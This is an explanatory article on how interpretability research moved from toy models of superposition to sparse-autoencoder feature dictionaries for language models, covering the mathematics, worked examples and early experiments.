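# From toy models of superposition to million-feature dictionaries: how much was ideas, and how much engineering and scale?

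## What is a feature dictionary?

A feature dictionary is a long list of directions in a neural network's internal state. Ideally, each direction stands for one concept the network represents, such as Arabic script or the Golden Gate Bridge, and adding a few directions together in the right amounts reproduces a given internal state. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks compute their outputs, build these dictionaries because a network's neurons rarely make sense on their own. Between 2022 and 2024, they went from studying small artificial networks to building dictionaries with millions of entries for two commercial language models, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.

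### Activations, neurons and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer then computes new numbers, called activations, from the earlier ones. The activations for one token at one place in the model form an activation vector. A vector with 512 entries is a point in a 512-dimensional space, called the activation space of that place.

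Most current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described their structure in a form that later interpretability work adopted. A transformer is a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer, which moves information from one token to another, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which works on each token separately. Both layers take their input from a running vector called the residual stream and add their output back to it. At any depth, the residual stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything earlier layers have added.

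The neurons are in the MLP layers. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function, such as the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Halfway through a fifty-layer model, there are about a hundred times as many neurons in the earlier layers as there are dimensions to carry their results.

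If every neuron stood for one thing, a person could read a model neuron by neuron. Some neurons in vision models come close to this, but it seems to be rare in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The paper also cites a well-known neuron in the vision model Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. When one is active, an observer can't tell from its value alone which of the unrelated inputs is present, and its effect on later layers is just as ambiguous.

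The residual stream has no neurons to read. In an MLP layer, each ReLU acts on a single neuron, which gives the individual coordinates a special status. No such function acts on the coordinates of the residual stream, so someone could rotate the whole space, adjust the surrounding weight matrices to match, and get a model with different coordinates but identical behaviour. Finding any meaningful directions there therefore requires a method other than reading individual coordinates.

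### Features and superposition

Features are the concepts that researchers hope to find in a model. The term has no settled definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and mainly used one: a feature is a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would represent with a dedicated neuron. In practice, a feature is a concept that the subject model (the model under study) is thought to represent as a direction in its activation space. The assumption that concepts correspond to directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, an activation vector is the sum of the directions of all the features present, each scaled by how strongly that feature is present.

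A 512-dimensional space has room for at most 512 directions that are all at right angles to one another, but many more that are nearly so. In superposition, a network uses these slightly overlapping directions to represent more features than it has dimensions. The overlap causes interference, in which one active feature makes several others appear faintly active. Elhage and colleagues argued that interference stays low when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, and they showed that small networks can learn such arrangements in training.

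*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), illustrates the role of sparsity with a network that has to store two on-off features in a single number. The network adds 1 for the first feature and subtracts 1 for the second. A ReLU applied to the number recovers the first feature, and a ReLU applied to its negative recovers the second. This fails only when both features are on, because they cancel to zero. If each feature is independently on for one input in a hundred, both are on for one input in ten thousand. Without the ReLU, a linear readout can account for only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

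Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, but neurons can be polysemantic without it. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features stored at right angles in a layer of two neurons. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, but the directions still do not overlap and no information is lost. A polysemantic neuron alone is therefore weak evidence of superposition, so Shi and colleagues define superposition by the directions of the features and by whether a decoder can read their values back, without reference to neurons.

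### The sparse autoencoder

Nobody knows a trained language model's features in advance. Researchers have only activation vectors, from which they must infer a set of directions and the amount of each direction in every vector. Mathematicians call this problem dictionary learning, and the set of learned directions is the dictionary. Since superposition implies more features than dimensions, the dictionary needs more directions than the activation space has dimensions. The widest dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained had 131,072 directions for a layer of 512 neurons, so they had to infer 131,072 amounts from each vector of 512 numbers, and infinitely many combinations would fit. Requiring nearly all the amounts to be zero makes a useful answer possible.

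A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a two-layer network that learns such a dictionary. Its first layer, the encoder, turns an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Its second layer, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original vector from that list. With single letters for the quantities, the version in *Towards Monosemanticity* is:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + a)

x̂ = Dz + b

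Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, averaged over the training activations

- x is the activation vector from the subject model, with n entries.
- z is the list of latent activations, with m entries, where m is usually much larger than n. Each entry belongs to one latent, a unit of the SAE's hidden layer.
- E is the encoder matrix. Each of its m rows holds the weights with which one latent detects its pattern.
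- a is a list of m encoder biases. A negative bias keeps a latent at zero until its pattern is strong enough.
- D is the decoder matrix. Each of its m columns is a direction in the subject model's activation space, and these columns are the dictionary.
- b is a vector of n numbers that the SAE subtracts at the start and adds back at the end, so that the latents describe departures from a typical activation.
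- x̂ is the reconstruction.
- λ is a positive number, set by the researchers, that fixes the price of activity.

The first term of the loss is the squared length of the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is λ times the sum of all latent activations (the ReLU prevents negative ones). Researchers actually want to minimize L0, the number of latents active on a token. But that count doesn't change when an activation changes slightly, so it provides no useful gradient for training, and the sum serves as a substitute. *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, a 2025 paper on measuring superposition with SAEs, describes the result as competition among the latents, in which each latent's activation must improve the reconstruction enough to justify its size.

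Without a further rule, an SAE could halve every latent activation and double the length of every dictionary direction, which would halve the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing every column of D at length 1. For Claude 3 Sonnet, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) let the lengths vary and multiplied each latent's activation by the length of its column inside the penalty, which has the same effect.

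The subject model stays fixed while the SAE is trained, and the SAE receives no labels for the texts, such as "in Arabic" or "mentions a bridge". People name the latents afterwards by examining the texts on which each one is active.

### A dictionary in two dimensions

A two-dimensional example shows how the penalty selects a description. The dictionary has three directions of length 1: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation is (1.2, 1.6), and b is zero. Two descriptions rebuild the activation exactly. One uses the first two directions, in amounts 1.2 and 1.6, and the other uses only the third, in amount 2.

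The reconstruction error is zero for both descriptions, so their losses differ only in the penalty, which is λ times 2.8 for the first and λ times 2 for the second. Training therefore favours the third direction at any value of λ. Because each direction has length 1, the sum of the amounts is the length of a path that starts at the origin, runs along dictionary directions and ends at the activation. The third direction gives a straight line, which is the shortest possible path.

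The encoder still has to find this description in a single step. Suppose that the SAE should also describe (2, 0) with the first latent alone and (0, 2) with the second alone. The first latent can have encoder weights of (1, −0.75), which give 2 on (2, 0) and 0 on (1.2, 1.6). The second can have weights of (−4/3, 1), which give 2 on (0, 2) and 0 on (1.2, 1.6). The third can have weights of (2.5, 2.5) and a bias of −5, which give 2 on (1.2, 1.6) and 0 on the other two activations. None of these encoder weights matches the corresponding dictionary direction. Bricken and colleagues saw the same pattern in their trained SAEs, where latents with similar dictionary directions had encoder weights that tilted away from one another, which reduced confusion between them.

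Halving the activation to (0.6, 0.8) leaves all three latents at zero, so the SAE reconstructs nothing, even though the activation still points exactly along the third direction. The encoder is a fast approximation to a search for the best combination of directions for each activation. The full search would be slower but would find the third direction.

A more serious weakness of the example is that a lower L1 penalty doesn't show that the third direction is a feature of the subject model. The penalty would be just as low if the model had only two features that happened to be present together in the proportion three to four. Bricken and colleagues met this problem in practice when they found hundreds of latents for the word "the" in different contexts, such as physics and mathematics, where they had expected one latent for the word and others for the subjects. They thought the L1 penalty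 might be pushing too far towards sparsity, though they also believed that the model does represent some of these combinations directly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, no method based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

This is why it helps to distinguish "latent" from "feature". A latent is a unit of the SAE, and it takes evidence to show that it matches a feature of the subject model. Anthropic's papers use "feature" for both. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), the paper on GPT-4, uses "latent", as do Shi and colleagues. Researchers choose the number of latents before training, so the size of a dictionary is not a count of the concepts in the model. Some latents may also never become useful. Of the nearly 34 million in the largest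 Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, only about 12 million were still active at the end of training.

### From toy models to GPT-4

| Date | Work | Subject model | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Elhage and colleagues | Toy networks trained on artificial features | For example 5 features in 2 dimensions, or 80 in 20 |
| October 2023 | Bricken and colleagues | One-layer transformer, MLP layer with 512 neurons | 512 to 131,072 latents |
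| May 2024 | Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet, residual stream at the middle layer | 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents |
| June 2024 | Gao and colleagues | GPT-4, residual stream five-sixths of the way through | 16 million latents |

The widest dictionary grew by a factor of 256 in less than eight months, from the one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet, while the loss function stayed almost the same. The GPT-4 dictionary kept the squared error but replaced the L1 penalty with TopK, a rule that keeps only a fixed number of the largest latent activations. Much of the mathematics was older than this work. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, a 2026 paper, credits AI safety researchers with importing from applied mathematics both dictionary learning and compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements.

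The researchers expected engineering to matter a great deal. In October 2023 Bricken and colleagues wrote that much of their field's agenda would now depend on solving "a difficult engineering and scaling problem". Templeton and colleagues began without knowing whether the method would fail on large models, either for practical reasons or because such models work in some fundamentally different way. After the Claude 3 Sonnet results, Anthropic reported that its experience in training large language models had carried over to the large dictionary runs. These researchers were judging their own work, and they did not separate the different kinds of contribution that "engineering" can cover. It can mean a change in the training procedure that leaves the method's aim and theory as they were, a larger compute budget, or software that can store and shuffle billions of activation vectors. Which steps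 on the path from toy models to GPT-4 needed a new idea, and which needed a training fix, more compute or better infrastructure?

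## How did toy models of superposition lead to the sparse autoencoder?

In 2022, superposition was a plausible explanation for polysemantic neurons, but Elhage and colleagues knew of no work that had clearly demonstrated it in a neural network. It would have been hard to demonstrate in a language model, because nobody had a list of the model's features to check against. So they trained very small networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen. The results showed that superposition does occur, and "Toy Models of Superposition" listed dictionary learning as one of three possible ways to deal with it. Anthropic also tried the alternatives before settling on the sparse autoencoder.

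### The toy model

Each input to the toy network is a list of feature values. A feature is zero on most inputs and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Each feature also has an importance, which sets how much an error on it adds to the loss, because some features help a real network's predictions more than others do. The network has to squeeze the list through a layer that has fewer dimensions than there are features, and then rebuild it:

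h = Wf

f̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + c)

Loss = Σᵢ Iᵢ(fᵢ − f̂ᵢ)², summed over the training inputs

- f is the list of n feature values. Each value is nonzero with probability p, so a small p means sparse features.
- h is the hidden layer, with m entries, where m is smaller than n. It corresponds to the activation vector of a language model.
- W is a matrix with one column per feature. Column Wᵢ is the direction that stands for feature i in the hidden layer.
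- Wᵀ is the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged. It measures how far h points along each feature's direction.
- c is a list of n biases.
- f̂ is the recovered list.
- Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

Elhage and colleagues compared this network with a linear version that lacks the ReLU. In one experiment they used five hidden dimensions and 20 features, each 0.7 times as important as the one before. The linear version gave the five most important features a dimension each and dropped the other fifteen, however sparse the features were. The ReLU version did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them in overlapping directions, beginning with the less important ones. A larger network with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly.

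The difference comes from how the two versions treat interference. Storing an extra feature lowers the error on that feature, but once the dimensions run out, its direction has to overlap with others and raises the error on those. In the linear version, every overlap, positive or negative, adds error, and storing the extra feature never lowers the total. In the ReLU version, when only one feature is active, any feature whose direction points away from it is correctly set to zero, so that overlap adds no error. A negative bias does the same for small positive overlaps.

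### Five features in two dimensions

The case of five features in two dimensions can be worked by hand. Each feature has a direction of length 1, and the directions are spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle. If only the feature at 0 degrees is active, with a value of 1, then each feature's output before the bias and the ReLU is the cosine of the angle between its direction and the active one. That gives 1 for the active feature, 0.309 for each of its two neighbours and −0.809 for each of the other two. A bias of −0.309 brings the neighbours down to zero, and the ReLU removes the negative values, so only the active feature is left.

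Now let the features at 0 and 144 degrees both be active, again with a value of 1:

| Direction | Only 0° active: before bias | Only 0° active: output | 0° and 144° active: before bias | 0° and 144° active: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0.691 | 0.191 | 0 |
| 72° | 0.309 | 0 | 0.618 | 0.309 |
| 144° | −0.809 | 0 | 0.191 | 0 |
| 216° | −0.809 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 288° | 0.309 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

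Neither active feature appears in the output, but the feature between them does, although it is absent from the input. If the features at 0 and 72 degrees are active together instead, both correctly come out at exactly 1 and the rest at zero. But five of the ten possible pairs are 144 degrees apart and fail, so the arrangement works only if two features are rarely active at once. Two or more features are active together on about 2% of inputs if each is active on 5% of them, and on 81% if each is active on half.

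The bias also lowers the active feature's output from 1 to 0.691. Lengthening the directions to about 1.2 and setting the bias to −0.447 brings it back to 1 and keeps its neighbours at zero, although features with smaller values still come out too low. Elhage and colleagues found a milder version of this solution in trained networks. With five equally important features, each active on 5% of inputs, the networks learned a regular pentagon with slightly negative biases and lengthened directions.

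Elhage and colleagues also trained the network on five features of unequal importance. When all five were always active, the network stored only the two most important, at right angles to each other. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent from 90%, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon.

### Sharp changes and regular shapes

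The switch from one arrangement to another can be abrupt. Elhage and colleagues studied it with two features and a single hidden dimension. The network can keep one feature and drop the other, or store them as +1 and −1 and lose information when both are active. They varied the importance of the second feature from 0.1 to 10 times that of the first, and p from 1 down to 0.01, and trained ten networks at each setting. The second feature was ignored, shared the dimension or had it to itself, and the boundaries between these outcomes were sharp, which they called a phase change.

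One boundary follows from a short calculation. Let the first feature have importance 1 and the second have importance I, no greater than 1. If the two share the dimension and both are active, each output is wrong by the smaller of the two values, which gives a mean squared error of 1/6. Both are active with probability p², so the expected loss from sharing is p²(1 + I)/6. If the network instead drops the second feature and always outputs its average value, the expected loss is I(p/3 − p²/4). Sharing gives the lower loss when p is below 4I/(2 + 5I), which is about 0.57 for two equally important features and 0.16 when the second is a tenth as important. The loss curves cross at that threshold, so the best weights jump from one arrangement to the other.

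Larger networks produced more shapes. With 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions, Elhage and colleagues measured what share of a dimension each feature received:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is feature i's direction rescaled to length 1. The numerator measures how strongly the network stores the feature, and the denominator adds up how much every feature, including i itself, lies along that direction. For the pentagon above, the sum is 2.5, so each feature gets 2/5 of a dimension. The measured values clustered at a few fractions: 3/4 for features arranged in a tetrahedron, 2/3 for a triangle, 1/2 for an opposite pair, 2/5 for a pentagon and 3/8 for a square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees). Several of these shapes are also solutions to the Thomson problem, the problem of how electrons that repel one another would spread out on a sphere.

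Real features differ in importance and frequency, and many occur together. Making one feature in the pentagon about 2.5 times rarer than the others collapsed the shape into two opposite pairs and dropped the rare feature. Features that always occurred together ended up at right angles where there was room, and side by side where there was less. When there was room for only one of them, the network stored their sum along a single direction and lost the difference between them. No dictionary can separate two features if the hidden layer has lost the information that distinguishes them.

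The networks described so far only store features and read them back, whereas an MLP layer computes with them. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained a network with 40 ReLU neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. When the features were always active, each neuron represented a single feature. Polysemantic neurons appeared as the features became sparser, and when each feature was active on one input in a thousand, all the neurons were highly polysemantic. The mix of neurons between these extremes resembles real models, where single-feature and polysemantic neurons often occur in the same layer. This evidence is only suggestive. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and suspected that the regular shapes were partly a peculiarity of the toy model.

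### Three possible remedies

Elhage and colleagues wanted a complete list of a model's features because it might support claims that the model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people. They proposed three ways to get one: train a model without superposition, find the feature directions of an ordinary model after training, or train a model with less superposition and then find its feature directions.

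In the toy model, an L1 penalty on the hidden layer easily removed superposition but raised the loss. *Toy Models of Superposition* predicted that removing superposition from a language model would hurt performance a lot. Language models know about people who are probably mentioned less than once in a million tokens, and giving every feature that rare its own neuron would require a much bigger network. The paper suggested that mixture-of-experts models might reduce this problem, because they run only some blocks of neurons on each token and can therefore have many more neurons for the same amount of computation.

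Finding the directions after a model has been trained is called dictionary learning, or sparse coding, and it doesn't affect the model's performance. Researchers had worked on the mathematical problem long before 2022. The difficulties that Elhage and colleagues listed were mostly practical. Nobody would know how many features to look for. The activations of a large language model would fill a table with millions of neurons on one side and billions of tokens on the other, and the dictionary might have to be a thousand or more times larger than the layer it described. They called this a major engineering challenge, different from the distributed training that AI companies were set up to do.

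They said much less about the combined approach, beyond suggesting that changes to a model's architecture might make its directions easier to find.

### Why Anthropic gave up on models without superposition

Bricken and colleagues initially thought the cleanest solution was a model without superposition, which they expected to be useful for research even if it performed badly. They tried several times to force activations to be sparse during training, in the extreme case allowing only one neuron to be active at a time. This eliminated superposition, but individual neurons still responded to several unrelated things.

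They explained the result with a small example. A model with a single neuron, which is either on or off, has to predict the next token. Every input contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and the correct token is different for each. The loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token, which is also used to train language models.

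Suppose the neuron turns on only for A. Then on the quarter of inputs that are A, the model predicts the token with certainty and has no loss. On the rest, it has to spread its prediction evenly over three tokens, for a loss of ln 3. Its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron turns on for both A and B, the model can always narrow the choice to two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss, even though no directions overlap.

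The outcome depends on the loss function. With squared error between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, both arrangements have an average loss of exactly 0.5, so training does not favour the polysemantic one. Bricken and colleagues noted that squared error can favour the monosemantic neuron when some features matter more than others. The 2022 toy model used squared error, which may be one reason training without superposition looked more promising there than it turned out to be. SAEs also use squared error, so their latents face less pressure to mix features in this way.

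Bricken and colleagues argued that the example of one neuron and four features extends to larger networks with very sparse activations, because each neuron can be considered on its own in the cases where it is active, and mixing features can still lower the loss there. The argument holds as long as useful features outnumber neurons, which was the original reason for suspecting superposition. A network with a neuron for every useful feature could keep them all apart. Together with the failed training runs, the argument persuaded them that changes in architecture could not produce fully monosemantic language models.

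### Why an autoencoder and not a stronger solver

That left dictionary learning on ordinary models. Mathematicians had developed many methods for dictionary learning. Given a dictionary, finding the sparsest combination of directions for an activation is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The classic methods approximate the answer by solving an easier version of the problem or by choosing directions one at a time. Bricken and colleagues tried several of them and found significant overfitting, meaning that a dictionary fits its training activations but not new ones.

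Computation was another reason to look for a different method. Bricken and colleagues believed that only a very large dataset would reveal the features of a model trained on varied text. An SAE can learn from a stream of billions of activations because its encoder replaces the search for each activation's features with a single step.

They also worried that a strong solver might recover structure that is present in the activations but that the language model cannot use. An SAE's encoder is much closer to what the model can compute, because an MLP layer also multiplies by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a nonlinear function. This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't guarantee that an SAE will find every feature the model uses. The model can extract a feature gradually over many layers, and an encoder with a single step may miss it.

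The SAE also performs the toy model's two steps in reverse order. The toy network compresses a long sparse list into a short vector, then expands it again with a matrix, a bias and a ReLU. An SAE starts with the short vector, expands it in the same way, then compresses the result and compares it with the original vector. Researchers can read the toy model's feature directions from W, but in a language model they have only the vectors, so the SAE has to learn the directions from them.

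### A test with known features

Late in 2022, before Anthropic had published any SAE results, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge at the AI safety company Conjecture tested whether an SAE could do this and described their results in Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space and used them as the true features. They gave the SAE only artificial activations, each a sum of about five of these features on average, in random amounts. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together.

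To score a dictionary, they took each true feature, found the learned direction most similar to it, and averaged these similarities. A score of 1 means that the dictionary contains every true direction. To their "slight surprise", a plain SAE with an L1 penalty recovered nearly all the true features. This worked with penalties from about 0.03 to 0.3, almost a factor of ten, and with up to eight times as many latents as features. But larger dictionaries needed larger penalties, so the two settings had to be tuned together.

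A real model has no true features to score against, so Conjecture looked for other signs that the settings were right. On the artificial data, three signs indicated roughly the right values. Latents began to die once the dictionary or the penalty was too large, the loss stayed almost flat over the range of good penalties, and dictionaries of different sizes agreed best when the smaller one had the right number of latents.

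The signs were much less clear on a language model with 31 million parameters. No latents died even in a dictionary of 102,400, the loss had no obvious best point, and the average similarity between dictionaries never exceeded about 0.4. Conjecture inferred very tentatively from the absence of dead latents that the model, whose residual stream had 256 dimensions, might have more than 100,000 features. If so, extracting the features of the largest models could cost more than training them.

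Sharkey later regretted publishing that number and strongly suspected that the SAEs had not trained for long enough. The loss also mistakenly divided the L1 penalty by the number of latents, which weakened the penalty in large dictionaries and made good settings harder to find. The artificial data may also have been too easy, with only two features per dimension. When readers raised this, Sharkey agreed that real networks probably have much stronger interference, which could explain a lot of the mismatch. In early 2023, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge reported a closer match between artificial and real data in *Minor sparse coding update*, but for a tiny language model with a 16-dimensional residual stream.

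The test showed that the simplest available method could recover features from superposition when the assumptions held. The conceptual step was modest, since Elhage and colleagues had already identified sparse coding as the problem to solve, and Anthropic was pursuing autoencoders independently. Sharkey later estimated that the report had saved the field 0.1 to 4 months.

### What the theory left open

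The toy model gave researchers a reason to expect sparse, overlapping directions, but no way to work out how many to look for. In the toy networks, the number of stored features depends on how sparse and how important the features are, and nobody knows either quantity for a language model. Conjecture tried to find the number from indirect signs in the data, but these stopped working when the data came from a real model.

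There was also no good measure of success. Bricken and colleagues spent considerable time looking for a single number that could serve as test loss does, starting with information-theoretic measures, but found nothing satisfactory. Reconstruction error is unreliable even in very simple cases, because it can be lower for the wrong dictionary than for the right one. Suppose two features point at right angles and each has a value of 1 when active. Both are active on half of all inputs, and each is active alone on a quarter. An SAE has two latents but can use only one at a time. If the latents match the true directions, the average squared error is 0.5. Turning each latent 30 degrees towards the other reduces the error to about 0.19.

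Later work made this problem look worse. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports that common measures of SAE quality are broadly similar for trained transformers and ones with random weights, across model sizes and layers. A good score on these measures therefore doesn't show that an SAE has found something the model learned. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) returns to artificial data, where researchers know the features and can see exactly how an SAE fails, and can test design changes before applying them to language models.

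Finally, the theory suggested a matrix, a bias and a ReLU, but not how strong to make the sparsity penalty, what to do about dead latents or how much data to train on. Conjecture used about 15 million activation vectors in the runs on its language model, while Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion for their one-layer model in 2023.

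## What made the first dictionary for a one-layer language model work?

In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues described SAEs that used the same basic method as Conjecture's but were trained on more than 500 times as much data. They also changed several details of the training, and this time people could make sense of most of the latents.

"Towards Monosemanticity" studied a transformer with a single block, a residual stream of 128 dimensions and an MLP layer of 512 neurons. The researchers trained it on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text. This is far more than such a small model needs, but they hoped the extra training would make its features cleaner. They also expected a one-layer model to have fewer features than a larger one, so small dictionaries that took little compute to train might cover them.

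A latent's effects are also easy to trace in a one-layer model, because only a nearly linear step follows the MLP layer. That step gives every possible next token a score, so researchers can calculate directly which tokens a latent makes more likely. But this simplicity also limits what the experiment can show, because features that act almost linearly on the output are more likely to be directions in the first place. Bricken and colleagues warned that their results might carry over less well to deeper models.

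Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents and concentrated on one with 4,096. In a sample of 100 million tokens, 168 of its latents were never active, and another 292 were active on fewer than one token in a million. They set these aside and evaluated the remaining 3,636.

### Testing the latents

One latent was active mainly on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent was active. The share was 98% where the latent was strongly active and 25% where it was barely active. No neuron was as specific to Arabic script. The neuron whose activity best matched the latent's responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

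Bricken and colleagues then gave the model a list of numbers to continue and held the latent at its highest recorded value. The model produced Arabic script instead of more numbers. This is stronger evidence than the examples of text, because the SAE learns only from activations, not from the model's output. A matching latent also appeared in a second transformer that differed only in its random starting weights, and the activity of the two latents had a correlation of 0.91. Across the whole dictionary, the median correlation with the closest match in the second model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

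Bricken and colleagues had picked the Arabic latent because it was easy to analyse. For a fairer sample, Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, rated 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. He looked at examples from the full range of activity because many polysemantic neurons look clear from their strongest examples alone. The scale went up to 14, and a score above 8 meant a latent was quite interpretable. The median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant Jermyn couldn't form a hypothesis. These scores depend on the judgement of one person who worked on the project.

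For a larger test, Anthropic's model Claude 2 wrote a description of each latent from examples, then used the description to predict how active the latent would be on new text. Its predictions were much better for latents than for neurons. Claude also judged whether the latent makes a given token more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

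Bricken and colleagues ran the same tests on a copy of the transformer with shuffled weights, which destroys everything the model has learned. Yet latents from the shuffled model had a higher median score for predicted activity than those from the real one. Many of them were active on just one token, such as "file", which makes them easy to describe. However, the shuffled model scored no better than chance when the test was to predict which tokens a latent makes more likely, and Jermyn also rated the real model's latents higher. The evidence that the dictionary describes the model, and not just the text, therefore comes mainly from the latents' effects on the output. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* later documented the same weakness of automated scores more widely.

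### How much of the layer the dictionary captured

Interpretable latents could still miss most of what the MLP layer does. To check this, Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text:

R = (L₀ − Lₛ) / (L₀ − L)

- R is the share of the layer's effect on loss that the dictionary recovers.
- L is the model's normal loss.
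- Lₛ is the loss with the SAE's reconstructions in place of the activations.
- L₀ is the loss with zeros in place of the activations.

The dictionary with 4,096 latents recovered 79% of the loss, and the one with 131,072 recovered 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues thought these percentages overstated how much of the layer the dictionaries explained. The baseline sets every neuron to zero, which may damage the model unusually badly and so make any reconstruction look good. In informal experiments, they reached similarly high percentages by training a transformer with a small MLP layer from scratch. They also expected a long tail of features, with each further gain in recovered loss requiring more latents than the last.

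### Two projects with fewer resources

Shortly before Anthropic's paper appeared, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) reported results from a similar method in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They mainly studied the residual streams of two openly available language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. In *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* (2023), co-author Robert Huben estimated that Anthropic's model had about 200,000 parameters, against 19 million and 300 million for the Pythia models, leaving out the parameters that convert tokens to vectors and back. Although the Pythia models were much larger, each of their SAEs took less than an hour to train on a single GPU.

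They also used language models to describe latents and predict their activity. The latents scored well above individual coordinates, random directions and the directions that two standard statistical methods found. This advantage was clearest in the early layers of Pythia-70M and almost disappeared in the last layer. The reconstructions were also rough. Using them in place of the residual stream at layer 2 raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40, making it about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens instead of 25.

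They had more trouble with MLP layers. Outside the early layers, so many latents were dead that there could be fewer live latents than neurons. A method that took little compute was enough to find interpretable latents in the residual stream, but it didn't reliably produce a wide dictionary for MLP layers, the kind that Bricken and colleagues studied.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, replicated Anthropic's experiment on a different one-layer model in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023). His SAE had 16,384 latents and took about 12 hours to train on one GPU. After excluding latents that were almost never active, he inspected the first eight, and six seemed interpretable. The SAE recovered 92% of the MLP layer's effect on loss, measured against a baseline that sets every activation to zero. Replacing every activation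 with the average one recovers 25% on the same scale. With that average as the baseline, the SAE would recover about 89%, so the choice of baseline makes little difference here.

| | Bricken and colleagues | Cunningham and colleagues | Nanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject model | One layer | 6 layers and 24 layers | One layer |
| Activations | MLP layer, 512 neurons | Mainly residual stream, 512 or 1,024 dimensions | MLP layer, 2,048 neurons |
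| Training vectors | 8 billion | 5 to 50 million | 2 billion |
| Encoder weights | Separate from the decoder | Same as the decoder | Separate from the decoder |

### Judging a run without a true objective

Bricken and colleagues had found no single measure of success, so they compared runs using reconstruction error, tests on artificial data, their own reading of the latents, and feature density histograms.

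A latent's density is the fraction of tokens on which it is active. The histogram shows how many latents have each density, on a logarithmic scale. It often had two peaks, which in one example lay at about one token in 100,000 and one in 10 million. Bricken and colleagues called the latents around the lower density the ultralow density cluster. Almost none of these seemed interpretable, while nearly all the latents in the high-density cluster did. The team preferred runs that put more latents in the high-density cluster and that reached rarer features within it.

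Histograms of latent density gave Bricken and colleagues a quick way to compare runs, but they had observed the link between density and interpretability only informally. In large dictionaries with a strong L1 penalty, the two clusters could overlap, and the researchers had to separate them with other statistics, such as each latent's bias and how closely its encoder weights matched its dictionary direction. The histograms also showed that wider dictionaries kept yielding more and rarer latents, and even 131,072 latents had apparently not captured every feature in a layer of 512 neurons.

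### The choices that seemed to matter

Bricken and colleagues made several changes to a standard autoencoder. They said theory and experiments supported these changes, but their paper reports no rigorous ablations, which test changes by removing one at a time. The team had made the changes at different stages of the project, and the changes could affect one another, so the paper gives intuition and anecdotal evidence for each instead.

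Training on more data made latents subjectively "sharper" and easier to interpret. Rare features give a good reason to expect this, since a feature present on one token in a million would appear about 15 times in Conjecture's 15 million vectors, but about 8,000 times in 8 billion. The independent evidence is mixed. Nanda's SAE kept recovering more of the loss throughout its 2 billion tokens, but Arthur Conmy trained SAEs on the same subject model and found that most had nearly stopped improving after about 245 million tokens (*My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs*, 2023). However, Conmy measured only sparsity and recovered loss, neither of which would necessarily show that the latents had become sharper.

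Bricken and colleagues collected 10 billion activation vectors and trained on just over 8 billion of them, using each only once. They said that not repeating data was important for the best results, and they listed repeated passes over the data among the things that seemed to increase the number of dead latents. They published no figures comparing single and repeated passes.

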